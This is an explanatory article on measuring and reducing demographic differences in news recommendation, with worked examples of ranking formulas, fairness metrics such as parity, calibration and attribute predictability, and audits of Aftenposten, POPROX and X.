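# Fairness in news recommendation: how to find, explain and reduce demographic differences in what people are shown

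## How a news recommender chooses stories and where group differences arise

A news recommender is software that picks which stories a person sees and in what order. Newspapers use recommenders to fill their front pages and apps, and social networks use them to fill feeds. A chatbot does a similar job when someone asks it for the day's news. Recommenders are meant to give different people different lists, but the lists can also differ systematically between groups. Men may get more sport than women, or young readers less politics than old ones. Traits such as gender, age, race and education are called demographic attributes. Research on fairness in news recommendation examines how large the differences between demographic groups are, what causes them, and which of them are unfair under a given definition of fairness.

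A growing share of news reaches people this way. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that social media and video networks had overtaken television and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used way to get news. Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%, according to the University of Oxford.

Most of the worry is about public-affairs news, which covers politics, government, the economy and other matters that people decide collectively. If a recommender shows one group less of it, members of that group may know less when they vote, and they are unlikely to notice because hardly anyone sees another person's feed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create for civic discourse and elections, and lists recommender design among the causes (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A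 Code-Level Audit of X*).

That worry is about readers. Whether writers and outlets get a fair share of attention is a separate question. If every reader saw the same front page and men had written all of it, readers would be treated equally but authors would not. Work on this second question includes *ProFairRec* (2022), a method for fairness to news providers, and *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), which studies whose posts language models select.

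### One reader's visit

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe the usual sequence in their survey *Personalized News Recommendation*. When a reader opens the site, the system selects a small set of candidate stories from the full stock and ranks them by how well they match the interests it has inferred. It then shows the top-ranked stories, records what the reader does, and updates the reader's profile.

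Aftenposten, a Norwegian national newspaper, makes a good concrete case, because Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, set out its rules in some detail (three of them work for Schibsted, the paper's owner). Editors decide which articles are in the pool at any moment, under house rules that guarantee a minimum number of certain types, such as opinion pieces. They also place the first four articles on the front page by hand, and three or four more further down. Software fills most of the remaining places. For subscribers it gives each article a score out of 100:

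score = 0.40 × popularity + 0.20 × recency + 0.20 × performance + 0.20 × personal relevance

Popularity counts recent clicks. Recency combines the time of publication with a news value that journalists set by hand, and performance measures how often people who saw the article on the front page have recently clicked it. These three parts are the same for every reader, so only personal relevance varies. It makes up a fifth of the score, which is enough to reorder a page. Suppose a football story scores 70, 80 and 60 on the shared parts, which gives it 28 + 16 + 12 = 56 points. If its personal relevance is 90 for one subscriber and 20 for another, its totals are 74 and 60. A story that scores 67 for both subscribers then ranks below the football story for the first and above it for the second.

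The personal term comes from collaborative filtering, which predicts what a reader will click from the clicks of people with similar histories. Aftenposten's version starts from a table with a row for each subscriber, a column for each article and a mark wherever that subscriber clicked. The software assigns each subscriber and each article a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a subscriber's list by an article's list reproduces the marks as closely as possible. It can then use the same multiplication to predict clicks on articles the subscriber has not opened.

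Other recommenders work from the text instead, which helps with new articles that nobody has clicked yet. POPROX, a research newsletter that sends people personalised selections of Associated Press stories, uses the NRMS model. NRMS turns the words of a headline into a list of numbers, combines the lists from stories a reader has clicked to make one list for that reader, and scores a new story by how closely its list matches the reader's (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025, *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*).

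Once the page loads, each story in the list counts as an exposure, whether or not the person notices it. Holzleitner and colleagues use the word more strictly, for articles that entered the visible part of the screen, which the industry calls impressions. A click is a tap that opens the story, and the click-through rate is the share of shown stories that the reader clicks. If a reader gets a list of 60 stories, scrolls through 20 and opens 3, the click-through rate is 5% on the broad count and 15% on the strict one. If one group scrolls further than another, the two counts can therefore show different gaps in click-through rate between the groups.

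Clicks are also a rough guide to interest. Higley and colleagues point out that many newsletter subscribers read the headlines and open nothing. People also open stories and close them at once. Aftenposten's analysts call a click cancelled if the reader stays five seconds or less, or reads less than a tenth of the article.

Every three hours, Aftenposten retrains its model on the last 21 days of subscribers' clicks. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations influence clicks, and those clicks influence later recommendations. Readers cannot click a story that never appeared on their page, so the next model has no direct evidence that they would have liked it.

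### Why a list can follow gender when the system has no gender field

The Aftenposten model, as Holzleitner and colleagues describe it, uses a table of clicks and no information about who the subscribers are. But if men in the data click football more often than women do, the lists of numbers that best reproduce the table will put heavy football readers close together, and most of that cluster will be men. The model will place a new subscriber who opens two match reports near this cluster and recommend what its members tend to click. Information that indirectly reveals a demographic attribute is called a proxy, and a history of clicks on sport is a fairly good proxy for gender. First names, followed accounts and time of day can also be proxies, which is why deleting the gender column often changes little.

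A reader's recommendations can reflect his own clicks and, separately, the habits of his group. For example, a man who clicks football may be shown more football because he clicked it, and less fashion because other football readers skip it. *FairRec* (2020) gives the example of a male reader whose history included both football and a Golden Globes story about the best actress award. An ordinary NRMS ranker put a sports story high on his list and a fashion story low, although the awards story was some reason to think he would want the fashion story.

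One way to look for such leakage is to train a second program to guess the reader's gender from the recommended list alone. *Gender In Gender Out* (Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson, 2022) did this with films and music. The accuracy of these guesses is called the list's attribute predictability.

Some platforms infer the attribute outright. *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña et al., 2025) quotes a settings page on X, formerly Twitter, which states that X assigns a gender "based on your profile and activity" to users who have not given one. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the developer Aras reports that a step in X's published feed code attaches a guessed gender, with a confidence score, to a viewer's request for posts. This is one person's reading, and the public code does not show what the guess is for. It may serve some purpose other than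 ranking, since X (2026) describes its ranker as relying on each user's engagement history, with no hand-built features for relevance.

### Where a difference can enter

**Supply.** A recommender can only rank stories that someone has published. If the pool holds forty sports stories and three on childcare policy, even a perfect ranker will run out of childcare policy stories after three. Narrowing the pool to a set of candidates can add further skew, as *FairRank* (2022) notes, and an audit of the ranking step alone would miss it.

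**Followed accounts.** On a social feed, many of the candidates come from accounts the person follows. In the X code released in 2025, which Bekavac and Mayer examined, the feed starts from about 1,700 posts, partly from followed accounts and partly from other accounts that the system rates as relevant. Two people with different follow lists will therefore see different news even if they have the same ranker. The follow list is only partly the person's own choice, because X also puts suggestions of whom to follow into the feed.

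**Training data.** A model that minimises its total error will fit the largest group best, because that group accounts for most of the errors. Filters on the training data can make this worse. Aftenposten trains its personal model only on subscribers and on articles with at least 100 clicks in the past 21 days, so an article read by 60 people from a small community would be left out unless enough other people clicked on it too. The shared part of the score does not correct for this, because popularity carries the largest weight and mostly reflects the tastes of whoever clicks most. POPROX had no click history of its own at the start, so its builders trained NRMS on MIND, a public dataset of clicks from Microsoft News. They have noticed that some topics are favoured and suspect that the mix of topics in the training data is the cause.

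X favours the posts with the highest scores. To score a post, it predicts the chance that a viewer will like, reply to, repost or block it, among other actions, then multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results. X can give different experiment groups different weights, but groups can see different posts even when their weights are identical. According to an early analysis of the 2023 release, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. The table applies that ratio to two invented viewers and two invented posts, counting only likes and replies.

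| Viewer and post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies often: council budget | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Replies often: immigration quarrel | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.39 |
| Rarely replies: council budget | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.154 |
| Rarely replies: immigration quarrel | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.094 |

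With equal weights, both viewers see the council budget first. When replies have a weight of 27, the viewer who often replies sees the quarrel first, while the other still sees the budget first. If men reply more than women, or younger people more than older people, the higher weight produces a group difference that was absent with equal weights.

Two groups can receive the same thirty stories in a different order, and because many people stop scrolling early, their position affects which ones people see. Aftenposten's top four stories are placed by hand and are the same for all readers, so personalisation can create differences only lower down. Stories near the top also get more clicks simply because of their position, and those clicks look like signs of interest when they are added to the training data.

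**Advertising.** Platforms insert ads among the ranked items, and an advertiser, such as a news outlet or a campaign, can ask to reach people of a certain age or gender. These ads are part of what a person sees, but the news ranker did not choose them, so an auditor should count them separately. The Digital Services Act bans advertising that relies on profiling with especially sensitive data. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues explain that EU data protection law does not include gender in that category, so the ban does not cover targeting by gender.

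### What an auditor can observe in each kind of system

A publisher has nearly all the data needed for an audit. Aftenposten logs which articles appeared on screen, which ones the subscriber opened, and how far and how long the subscriber read. Outsiders depend on the publisher's willingness to share data. Holzleitner and colleagues could not share theirs and printed only rounded counts. POPROX is an exception because it is designed to let outside teams run experiments on a live recommender. Its subscribers have agreed to take part in research, and its surveys include demographic questions.

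Social media companies keep their feeds' logs private and publish, at best, part of the code. Bekavac and Mayer could read some of X's rules completely, such as the removal of posts older than 48 hours. But the 30 weights in the code are all set to zero by default, and X keeps the real values elsewhere. The ranking model runs as an outside service that the release does not include. In January 2026, X published a rewritten system that leaves the selection to a model built on Grok, its own language model. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argues that biases once readable in the code are now inside the trained model. Researchers therefore audit feeds mainly from their outputs, which they collect from real users or from automated accounts that follow fixed rules. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer at least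 one feed that does not use profiling, which auditors can compare with the personalised feed.

Language models are also hard to inspect, but an auditor can keep almost everything about a request constant. They can send the same request a hundred times with "I am a woman" and a hundred times with "I am a man", and any consistent difference between the answers comes from those words. Other studies vary different inputs. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) has models choose which of three articles on one topic to publish, with each source named. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compares the outlets returned by models with web search against those returned by ordinary search engines, which is useful because a model often has to pick from the results its search tool returns. Pagan and colleagues add information in steps, first the text of a post, then its likes and its author's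 follower count, then the author's demographics, to see at which step a skew appears. Because the auditor writes the prompts, these designs don't show what ordinary users ask, how often they mention their age or gender, or what a chatbot has stored about them from earlier conversations.

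## Deciding which differences count as unfair

Whether a gap between two groups is unfair depends on what their recommendations should look like, and researchers have proposed several standards that can't all be met at once. Five cover most of what a news auditor needs: equal exposure, recommendations that don't reveal the reader's group, equal usefulness, consistency with each reader's own history, and a guaranteed minimum of public-affairs news.

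They are easier to compare on an invented site that shows every reader ten stories. Its readers fall into two groups of equal size, A and B, and everyone in a group has the same click history. Sport makes up 40% of group A's past clicks and 20% of group B's, while public affairs makes up 20% of group A's and 40% of group B's. The site could match the mix of topics it shows each group to that group's past clicks, or it could show everyone the same mix.

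| | Sport | Public affairs | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A's past clicks | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Group B's past clicks | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| List that copies A's history | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| List that copies B's history | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Same mix for both | 3 | 3 | 4 |

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity holds when groups get the same mix of stories on average. The auditor works out a topic's share of each reader's list, averages the shares within each group, and subtracts:

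parity gap = average share in group A's lists − average share in group B's lists

For sport, the lists that copy history have a gap of 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points. If each list has three sport stories, the gap is zero. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter version by Kamishima and Akaho, in which every item must have the same chance of reaching a reader regardless of the reader's group.

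Parity's main advantage is that it requires few assumptions. An auditor needs exposure records and group labels, but doesn't have to guess what anyone wants. Under parity, a platform can't justify a gap with click data that its own rankings helped to produce.

One objection to parity is that people want different things. If A's readers really like sport more, equalizing the lists removes a sport story from each of theirs and gives each of B's readers one they would probably skip. Parity also compares only averages, so it can hide differences within a group. If half of A's readers got six sport stories and the other half got none, the average would still be three. Three stories at the top of a list also count the same as three at the bottom unless the auditor gives higher places more weight.

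### Attribute predictability

Counting topics only finds differences in the topics someone thought to count. *FairRec* uses a broader test, and counts a list as more unfair the higher its attribute predictability:

predictability = readers whose group the program guesses correctly ÷ all readers

The result means little without a baseline. In the *FairRec* data, 2,484 of the 4,228 readers with a known gender were men, so a program that always answered "man" would have been right 59% of the time. The researchers removed some of the men to make the groups equal in size, which lowered the baseline to 50%. Predictions from randomly ordered lists were then right about 50% of the time, as expected.

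On the example site, a program can always tell A's readers from B's by counting the sport stories in a list, because A's readers get four and B's get two. Real lists vary more. Suppose the site instead filled each place at random, with a 40% chance of a sport story for A's readers and a 20% chance for B's. The best rule based only on the sport count would be to guess A whenever a list has three or more sport stories, and B otherwise. It would be right about 76% of the time, even though the parity gap is 20 points in both cases.

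Predictability can also be high when parity looks perfect. If everyone gets three sport stories, but group A's are always about football and group B's are always about gymnastics, the gap for sport is zero and the program again predicts the group correctly every time. But if even the best possible program does no better than chance, the lists carry no information about the group, so the average share of every topic must be the same for both groups.

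The predictability score doesn't measure harm. From a score of 70%, an auditor can't tell which group is worse off, or whether the stories that revealed a reader's group were about tax policy or celebrity gossip. A recommender that showed everyone the same ten trivial videos would pass. If a man has opened football stories for years, his recommendations will also suggest that he is a man, and hiding this means leaving out stories he likes. The score also depends on the program that guesses the reader's group, so a weak program makes any recommender look fair.

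### Equal usefulness

A third approach lets the lists differ as long as they serve each group equally well. Ekstrand and colleagues take an ordinary measure of quality and average it separately for each group:

usefulness of group G = sum of the quality scores of G's lists ÷ number of G's lists

The quality score can be the number of clicks, a measure of how accurately the system predicted them, or the reader's answer to a survey question. The auditor then tests whether the groups' average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

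Suppose A's readers open 20% of the sport stories they see and 10% of other stories, while B's open 10% of sport stories and 15% of the rest. The lists that copy history contain four sport stories out of ten for A's readers and two out of ten for B's. A's readers then average 4 × 0.20 + 6 × 0.10 = 1.4 clicks, and B's average 2 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.15 = 1.4, so the lists are equally useful to both groups even though they break parity. If both groups get three sport stories instead, parity is restored, but the averages fall to 1.3 for A's readers and 1.35 for B's.

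This standard is close to what people use a recommender for, and it usually has a clear remedy, which is to improve the lists of whoever is worse off. Ekstrand and colleagues stress that a good list for one reader, unlike a job or a place on a course, uses up nothing that another reader needs, so they warn against closing a gap by making the better lists worse. The gap is zero whether both groups average 1.4 clicks or 0.4, so an auditor should also report each group's average to show whether this has happened.

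The quality score is hard to get right because, as Ekstrand and colleagues point out, two equally satisfied people may behave differently. If B's readers tend to get what they need from headlines, they will click less and look badly served when they aren't. Measuring satisfaction can also miss unfairness. In their example of a job site, women might be as happy with their recommendations as men while seeing worse-paid jobs. Similarly, a group of readers might be content with a feed that left out the election.

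### Calibration

The fourth standard compares readers with their own past. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, written at Netflix, starts from a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films and should expect recommendations in about that proportion. Calibration means matching the mix of topics in a reader's list to the mix in that reader's past clicks. Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions:

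mismatch = Σ p(t) × log( p(t) / q̃(t) )

p(t) is topic t's share of the reader's history, and the sum runs over all topics. q̃(t) is 99% of the topic's share of the list plus 1% of its share of the history. The 1% term avoids dividing by zero when a topic is missing from the list. The score is 0 when every topic has the same share of the list as of the history.

The lists that copy history score 0 for both groups. The equal lists put each group one sport story away from its history. If the auditor counts only sport and non-sport, these lists score 0.022 for A and 0.025 for B. B's score is slightly worse because the measure is more sensitive to errors in small interests. Steck treats a drop from 2% to 1% as more serious than one from 50% to 49%. The scores also depend on the choice of categories, and splitting non-sport into public affairs and everything else raises both to 0.033.

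Without calibration, a user's less frequent interests can disappear from their recommendations. Suppose a program's only information about a user is that they choose romance films 70% of the time and action films 30%. Always predicting romance will be right 70% of the time, whereas predicting each genre in proportion to the user's habits will be right 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% of the time. Training only for accuracy therefore favours dropping the action films altogether. Steck found this pattern in a large public set of film ratings. Among the tenth of users whose recommendations matched their viewing least well, documentaries made up about 3% of what they had watched and almost none of their top 50 recommendations.

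*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) defends proportional lists as useful, because a list of ten romances is worthless on the evenings when the user wants action. In the paper's example, where the user can watch only one film, the most useful long list is proportional to the user's tastes.

To build such lists, Steck adds one film at a time, choosing whichever gives the highest total of

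(1 − λ) × predicted relevance − λ × mismatch

where λ runs from 0 to 1. Moving λ from 0 to 0.5 cut the average mismatch of ten-film lists from 0.677 to 0.274. Recall, the share of films set aside for testing that made it into the list, slipped only from 0.209 to 0.199. At λ = 0.99 the mismatch was 0.054, but recall had fallen to 0.090.

Steck presents calibration as fairness among one person's interests, which differs from fairness among people. An auditor can still compare the typical mismatch in each group, and may find, for example, that women's smaller interests disappear more often than men's. But a site can pass that test and still show the groups very different news. The main objection to calibration is that it takes a reader's history as given. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) note in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers, that a reader who has only followed one topic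 will get a calibrated list with only that topic.

### A minimum of public-affairs news

All four standards so far can hold on a site that shows nobody any politics. If both groups' histories contain no public-affairs stories, lists without any are calibrated and equal, reveal nothing about the reader's group through their politics, and may please everyone. A floor rules this out. It requires that, for every reader,

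public-affairs stories in the first K places ≥ m

and the auditor reports what share of each group falls short.

With K = 10 and m = 3, the list that copies A's history fails because it has only two public-affairs stories. Replacing one of its four "everything else" stories with a public-affairs story fixes this and keeps A's four sport stories. B's list, with four public-affairs stories, and the equal lists, with three each, already pass. A floor is compatible with either answer to the sport question, although A's list no longer matches A's history on every topic. Aftenposten's editors already place the top four stories by hand for everyone, and could meet a floor like this before any personalisation starts.

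The argument for a floor is that ignorance of public affairs harms people however much their neighbours know. But someone has to decide whether three stories is the right number and whether a story about a minister's divorce counts, and readers can scroll past all three. A site that gives one group three public-affairs stories and another group eight would still meet the floor, so the gap between groups needs to be checked as well.

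### Four views of what a news recommender is for

A floor also needs a justification that would persuade a reader who only wants football news. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, looks for one in theories of democracy. The media have two main roles, to inform citizens and to provide a forum for different opinions, and theories differ in how much importance they give each role.

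On the liberal view, citizens decide for themselves what they need to know, and their main political act is voting. A recommender should follow their interests and give prominence to the main political issues, especially before elections. Someone who prefers celebrity news is doing nothing wrong. Helberger says that even a filter bubble, a feed that only repeats a person's existing interests, can be useful because it can help experts become more expert. But the recommender must track what readers really want, and advertisers and political parties must not steer it. Helberger accepts that everyone should arguably get some information, such as news of a political or economic crisis, but adds that the general part of the website could supply it.

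On the participatory view, citizens have more responsibility because they govern together and should not ignore politics. Editors therefore use the recommender to draw attention to what citizens should know. Helberger suggests that it could nudge someone who reads a lot of sport or celebrity news towards some politics. On the deliberative view, people form their opinions by meeting opposing ones, so a good list challenges the views of its particular reader. It also gives opinions equal space, whereas a liberal recommender could give more space to popular ones. Critical theories, which Helberger covers only briefly, favour marginalised voices and allow a provocative tone.

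Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard, since the same recommender can do well on one view and badly on another. Four views may also be too few, as *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that this literature neglects agonism, a family of theories in which political conflict is permanent and democracy should make room for it.

Helberger then joined computer scientists and others in turning the four views into numbers. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, propose five metrics:

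- **Calibration** is Steck's score, which they apply to an article's style and difficulty as well as its topic.
- **Fragmentation** measures how little two readers' lists overlap in the events they cover. The formula is 1 − (1 − s) × Σ s^(d−1) × A_d, where A_d is the overlap between the top d places of the two lists, and s, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly lower places lose weight. Identical lists score 0 and lists with nothing in common score 1. The site's score is the average over all pairs of readers.
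- **Activation** is half the difference between the average emotional strength of the recommended articles and that of all available articles.
- **Representation** uses the same divergence as calibration, but compares the opinions in a list with a target mix of opinions.
- **Alternative voices** is (q⁺/p⁺) ÷ (q⁻/p⁻). Here q⁺ and p⁺ count mentions of people from minority groups in the list and in the pool of available articles, and q⁻ and p⁻ do the same for everybody else. If a pool has 100 minority mentions and 900 others, and a list has 2 and 8, the score is 2.25. By the formula a score above 1 means that the list favours minorities, although one sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round.

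Their targets depend on the view of democracy. A dash means that they set no target.

| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration to topic | Close match | Looser match | – | – |
| Calibration to style | Close match | Close match | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | As in society | All opinions equal | Reverse of society |
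| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

The liberal and participatory views lead to opposite conclusions about the same gap on the example site. A's readers get four sport stories and B's get two, which exactly matches their reading histories, so on the liberal view the recommender is working well. On the participatory view, readers can be shown different articles but should see the same topics. The lists fail that standard, most seriously because A's readers get half as many public-affairs stories as B's. More data wouldn't settle the disagreement, since both sides already accept the figures.

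Most of the metrics compare a recommended list with the articles available that day, so they can't detect a poor supply of news. The alternative voices metric goes up even when an article mentions minorities only to attack them. In the original version, only the fragmentation metric took the order of stories into account. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) extended this to all five metrics in *RADio*, arguing that people are less likely to notice stories further down the list.

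### Do past clicks show what readers want?

Calibration relies on readers' click histories, which can reflect what the site showed them rather than what they prefer. Suppose the site used to show A's readers 40 sport stories and 60 others, and B's readers 20 sport stories and 80 others. Both groups opened 5% of the sport stories and 5% of the others, so A's readers clicked two sport stories and three others, and B's clicked one and four. Their histories are 40% and 20% sport, as in the example, yet the two groups have identical tastes. The whole difference came from the site, but calibrated lists would preserve it, and it would count as fair.

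An auditor can check for this by comparing click-through rates topic by topic. Here the rate is 5% everywhere, which gives no reason to show A more sport. The check helps, but clicks are still an imperfect measure of taste, since people also open things they don't value. Tastes also change. Lin et al. (2024) describe a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers, then moved to historical novels and later to science fiction. A list that matched her full history would look well calibrated but feel out of date to her.

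Defenders of calibration can reply that parity still involves judgements about what people should read, but whoever sets the rule makes them instead of the reader. In the example, when the site switches to equal lists, B's readers gain a sport story and lose a public-affairs story that many of them would have opened, only because of what another group reads. Someone with participatory views should dislike that too. The floor does better here because it raises A from two public-affairs stories to three and leaves B with four.

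Parity applies to group averages, so the objection that it overrides readers is partly overstated. A football fan in group B could still get six sport stories, but other readers in B would then have to get fewer to keep the average at three, so the rule still leaves someone worse off. Ekstrand and colleagues mention a gentler approach by Li and co-authors, in which each reader chooses which attributes should not influence their recommendations.

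The two standards are also less far apart than they look. To stop calibration from trapping people in old interests, Steck suggests blending each reader's history with a broader mix, such as the average of all users:

target = β × average mix + (1 − β) × reader's own mix

Sport makes up 30% of the average reader's history on the example site. At β = 0, the target shares of sport are 40% for A and 20% for B, which is plain calibration. At β = 0.5 they are 35% and 25%, and at β = 1 both are 30%, which is parity. The dispute between calibration and parity is therefore partly about how much weight to give a reader's own history.

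The weight given to a reader's history can reasonably differ by topic. Seeing two football stories where someone else sees four probably harms no one, so history should count for a lot in sport, provided that the groups had similar chances to click. A badly informed vote affects other people, so the case for following history is much weaker in public affairs. A recommender could therefore let sport coverage follow readers' habits but show everyone a minimum amount of public affairs news.

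### Choosing and stating a standard before looking at the data

An auditor who picks the fairness standard after seeing the results can often reach whichever verdict they like. In *A Comparative Fairness Study in News Recommendation Systems*, Salcedo and Bellogín ran six algorithms on a week of clicks from a Norwegian newspaper and scored them with several fairness metrics. One metric measured how evenly ranking quality was spread across types of article, and another measured whether each type had the same chance of reaching the top. For all five article attributes, an algorithm that recommends the most popular stories came first or second on the first metric and last or second to last on the second. The study's metrics mostly concerned fairness to types of article rather than to groups of readers, but the verdict can depend on the choice of metric in both cases.

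*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that scores on the *RADio* metrics are neither good nor bad in themselves, so someone has to decide which scores to aim for.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues recommend that a publisher first settle on a view of democracy with its editors, and only then choose metrics and decide how much accuracy to give up for them. An outside auditor has no editorial mission, and a commercial platform can fairly say that it never promised to educate anyone. In these cases, it helps to look for differences that several views of democracy would condemn. If a man and a woman have clicked the same stories but get different lists because of their gender, that violates both the liberal principle of following each reader's choices and the participatory principle of inclusion.

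The standard should start from a harm. Ekstrand and colleagues consider a clear description of the harm more important than putting it in the right category. The auditor then needs to set in advance every choice that could later be adjusted to change the answer: the groups, the number of places in the list, the weight of each place, the rules for sorting stories into topics, the formula, and the smallest gap that matters.

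For the example site, the harm could be that some readers vote without having seen the main issues covered. The auditor would record the first ten stories on each reader's page every morning for four weeks, and two people who don't know the reader's group would decide which stories count as public affairs. The site would fail if more than 5% of either group averaged fewer than three public affairs stories a day, or if that percentage differed between the groups by more than two points. The auditor would also publish the parity gap and the calibration scores, but would state in advance that they don't affect the verdict. If the audit found a striking gap in another topic, that would be a good subject for the next one.

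## Obtaining demographic labels and records of what people saw

For an audit like the one planned for the example site, auditors need to know which group each reader belongs to and what appeared on each reader's page, but few start with both. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *DomainDemo* that the data that platforms give researchers usually lack demographic information, while surveys that ask for it are often too small for researchers to learn much about individual sites.

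### Asking, matching and guessing

The most direct way to label people is to ask them. Self-report also covers traits that official records leave out, such as a non-binary gender. Its main weakness is that samples are small. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a panel of 1,000 will include about 50 of its members, roughly 25 men and 25 women. People who agree to share their feeds may also differ from those who refuse, and the auditor can't check this without the feeds of those who refused.

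Matching accounts to voter records gives much larger samples. DomainDemo covers the links that more than 1.5 million American Twitter users shared between May 2011 and April 2022, by age, gender, race, party and state. The researchers took names and locations from the profiles of 290 million accounts in a 10% sample of all tweets, then searched for the same full names in voter data from the company TargetSmart. They dropped names with ten or more exact matches, and accepted a pair only if no other account or voter with that name was in the same city or state. This excludes most people with very common names, people who use pseudonyms and anyone who isn't registered to vote.

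Some of the resulting labels are estimates. Age and gender come from the voter file, which records gender only as male or female, but TargetSmart infers race in most states. Party registration is missing for 20 states, where 42.7% of the panel live, so Yang and colleagues mainly use the company's estimate of how likely each person is to vote Democratic. Among registered Democrats and Republicans, this estimate matches registration 94% of the time. TargetSmart keeps its methods secret. The panel has proportionally more white people and fewer Hispanic and Asian people than a representative sample of registered voters on Twitter.

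From these labels Yang and colleagues calculate how far each site's sharers lean towards one group. For gender the formula is

leaning = (w − m) ÷ (w + m)

where w is the proportion of women in the panel who shared the site, m is the same proportion for men, and both count only people who shared at least one link to any site. CNN scores −0.033, which means that women were about 94% as likely as men to share it. In the version for party, CNN's score of −0.132 means that Republicans were about 77% as likely as Democrats to share it. Democrats also shared more sites overall, 74.9 on average against 54.5 for Republicans, which tends to push scores towards the Democrats.

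DomainDemo records what people shared, so it can't replace a record of what they saw. People share articles that no feed recommended to them, and they see many stories that they never share.

Without a survey or a file to match, auditors have to guess people's demographics. They can use software to infer gender from how often men and women have a given first name, or to estimate age and race from a profile photo. They can also use the words people write and the accounts they follow. This is cheap and covers almost everyone, but a name that is common in several groups is weak evidence of which one a person belongs to, and many profiles have no photo of their owner.

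### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose that sport makes up 40% of what 1,000 readers in group A see and 30% of what 1,000 readers in group B see, and that a program puts 15% of each group in the wrong one. The 1,000 people labelled A are then 850 real members of A and 150 members of B. The averages become

labelled A: 0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 30% = 38.5%

labelled B: 0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 40% = 31.5%

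The true gap of 10 points has shrunk to 7. For two groups of equal size with the same error rate e,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

An auditor who knows e can correct for this by dividing the measured gap by 0.7, which gives 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 points. The auditor can estimate e by asking a few hundred of the labelled people which group they belong to. The correction also widens the margin of error, from ±2 points to about ±2.9. Detecting the smaller measured gap takes roughly twice as many people, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

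Mislabelling distorts the measured gap much more when one group is small. If A has 900 readers and B has 100, the same 15% error rate puts 135 members of A into the group labelled B, where they outnumber the 85 actual members of B. The measured gap is then only 3.7 points.

These calculations assume that labelling errors are unrelated to what people read. When a program guesses demographics from behaviour, the errors often are related to reading, and they can then create a false gap. In a hypothetical example, men and women see the same amount of sport, with half of each group getting 50% and the other half 20%. A program that treats an interest in football as a sign of being male labels 70% of the heavy sport readers and 30% of the light ones as men. The people it labels as men see 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41% sport, and those it labels as women see 29%. The program guesses gender no better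 than chance, but it produces a gap of 12 percentage points.

An auditor should therefore avoid labels that come from the behaviour under study, such as X's inferred gender, which X bases partly on the user's activity.

### Groups formed from behaviour alone

In *Beyond Demographics*, Steindl, Kolb and Neidhardt (2025) sorted readers of the Austrian news site DER STANDARD into communities with similar behaviour, without using demographic labels, and compared how well recommenders served each community. They found that small changes in how they formed the communities considerably affected both the communities themselves and the quality of the recommendations.

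In an earlier thesis, *Evaluating the Fairness of News Recommender Algorithms Within Detected User Communities*, Steindl (2024) built 45 versions of a network of 12,724 active users. Some versions linked people who read similar articles, and others linked people who voted on or replied to each other's comments. Steindl then divided each network into communities with two standard algorithms, Louvain and Infomap, and scored how well the two divisions agreed, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The score was below 0.1 for 28 of the 45 networks.

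The highest score was 0.73, for a network that linked two people only if there were at least four votes between them. When two votes were enough, agreement fell to 0.07. Steindl picked the network on which the two programs agreed most, which is a reasonable rule because it doesn't depend on the recommendations. Without such a rule, a researcher could try many groupings and report the one with the most striking gap. That network had three large communities with 7,821 members in total. The other 39% of users belonged to no community of at least 750 people, so the comparison left them out.

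Steindl then trained several recommenders and checked how many of their top ten stories each person had read. The table shows results for the most accurate recommender, SLIM, and two versions of another, VAE. The fairness-aware version adds a second program that tries to detect the reader's community, and the recommender learns to make that detection harder.

| Recommender | Community A (3,957 people) | Community B (2,252) | Community C (1,612) | Average gap between pairs |
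| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLIM | 30.6% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 7.8 points |
| VAE | 28.6% | 29.8% | 37.5% | 5.9 points |
| Fairness-aware VAE | 27.9% | 28.5% | 36.1% | 5.5 points |

The fairness-aware version narrowed the gap by less than half a point, and all three communities got slightly less accurate lists. It had a somewhat larger effect on variety. Steindl scored variety from 0 (all ten stories came from one section of the site) to 1 (all came from different sections). Community C's score rose from 0.50 to 0.56, while A's stayed at about 0.75. Steindl and colleagues also describe the improvements from fairness-aware algorithms as marginal.

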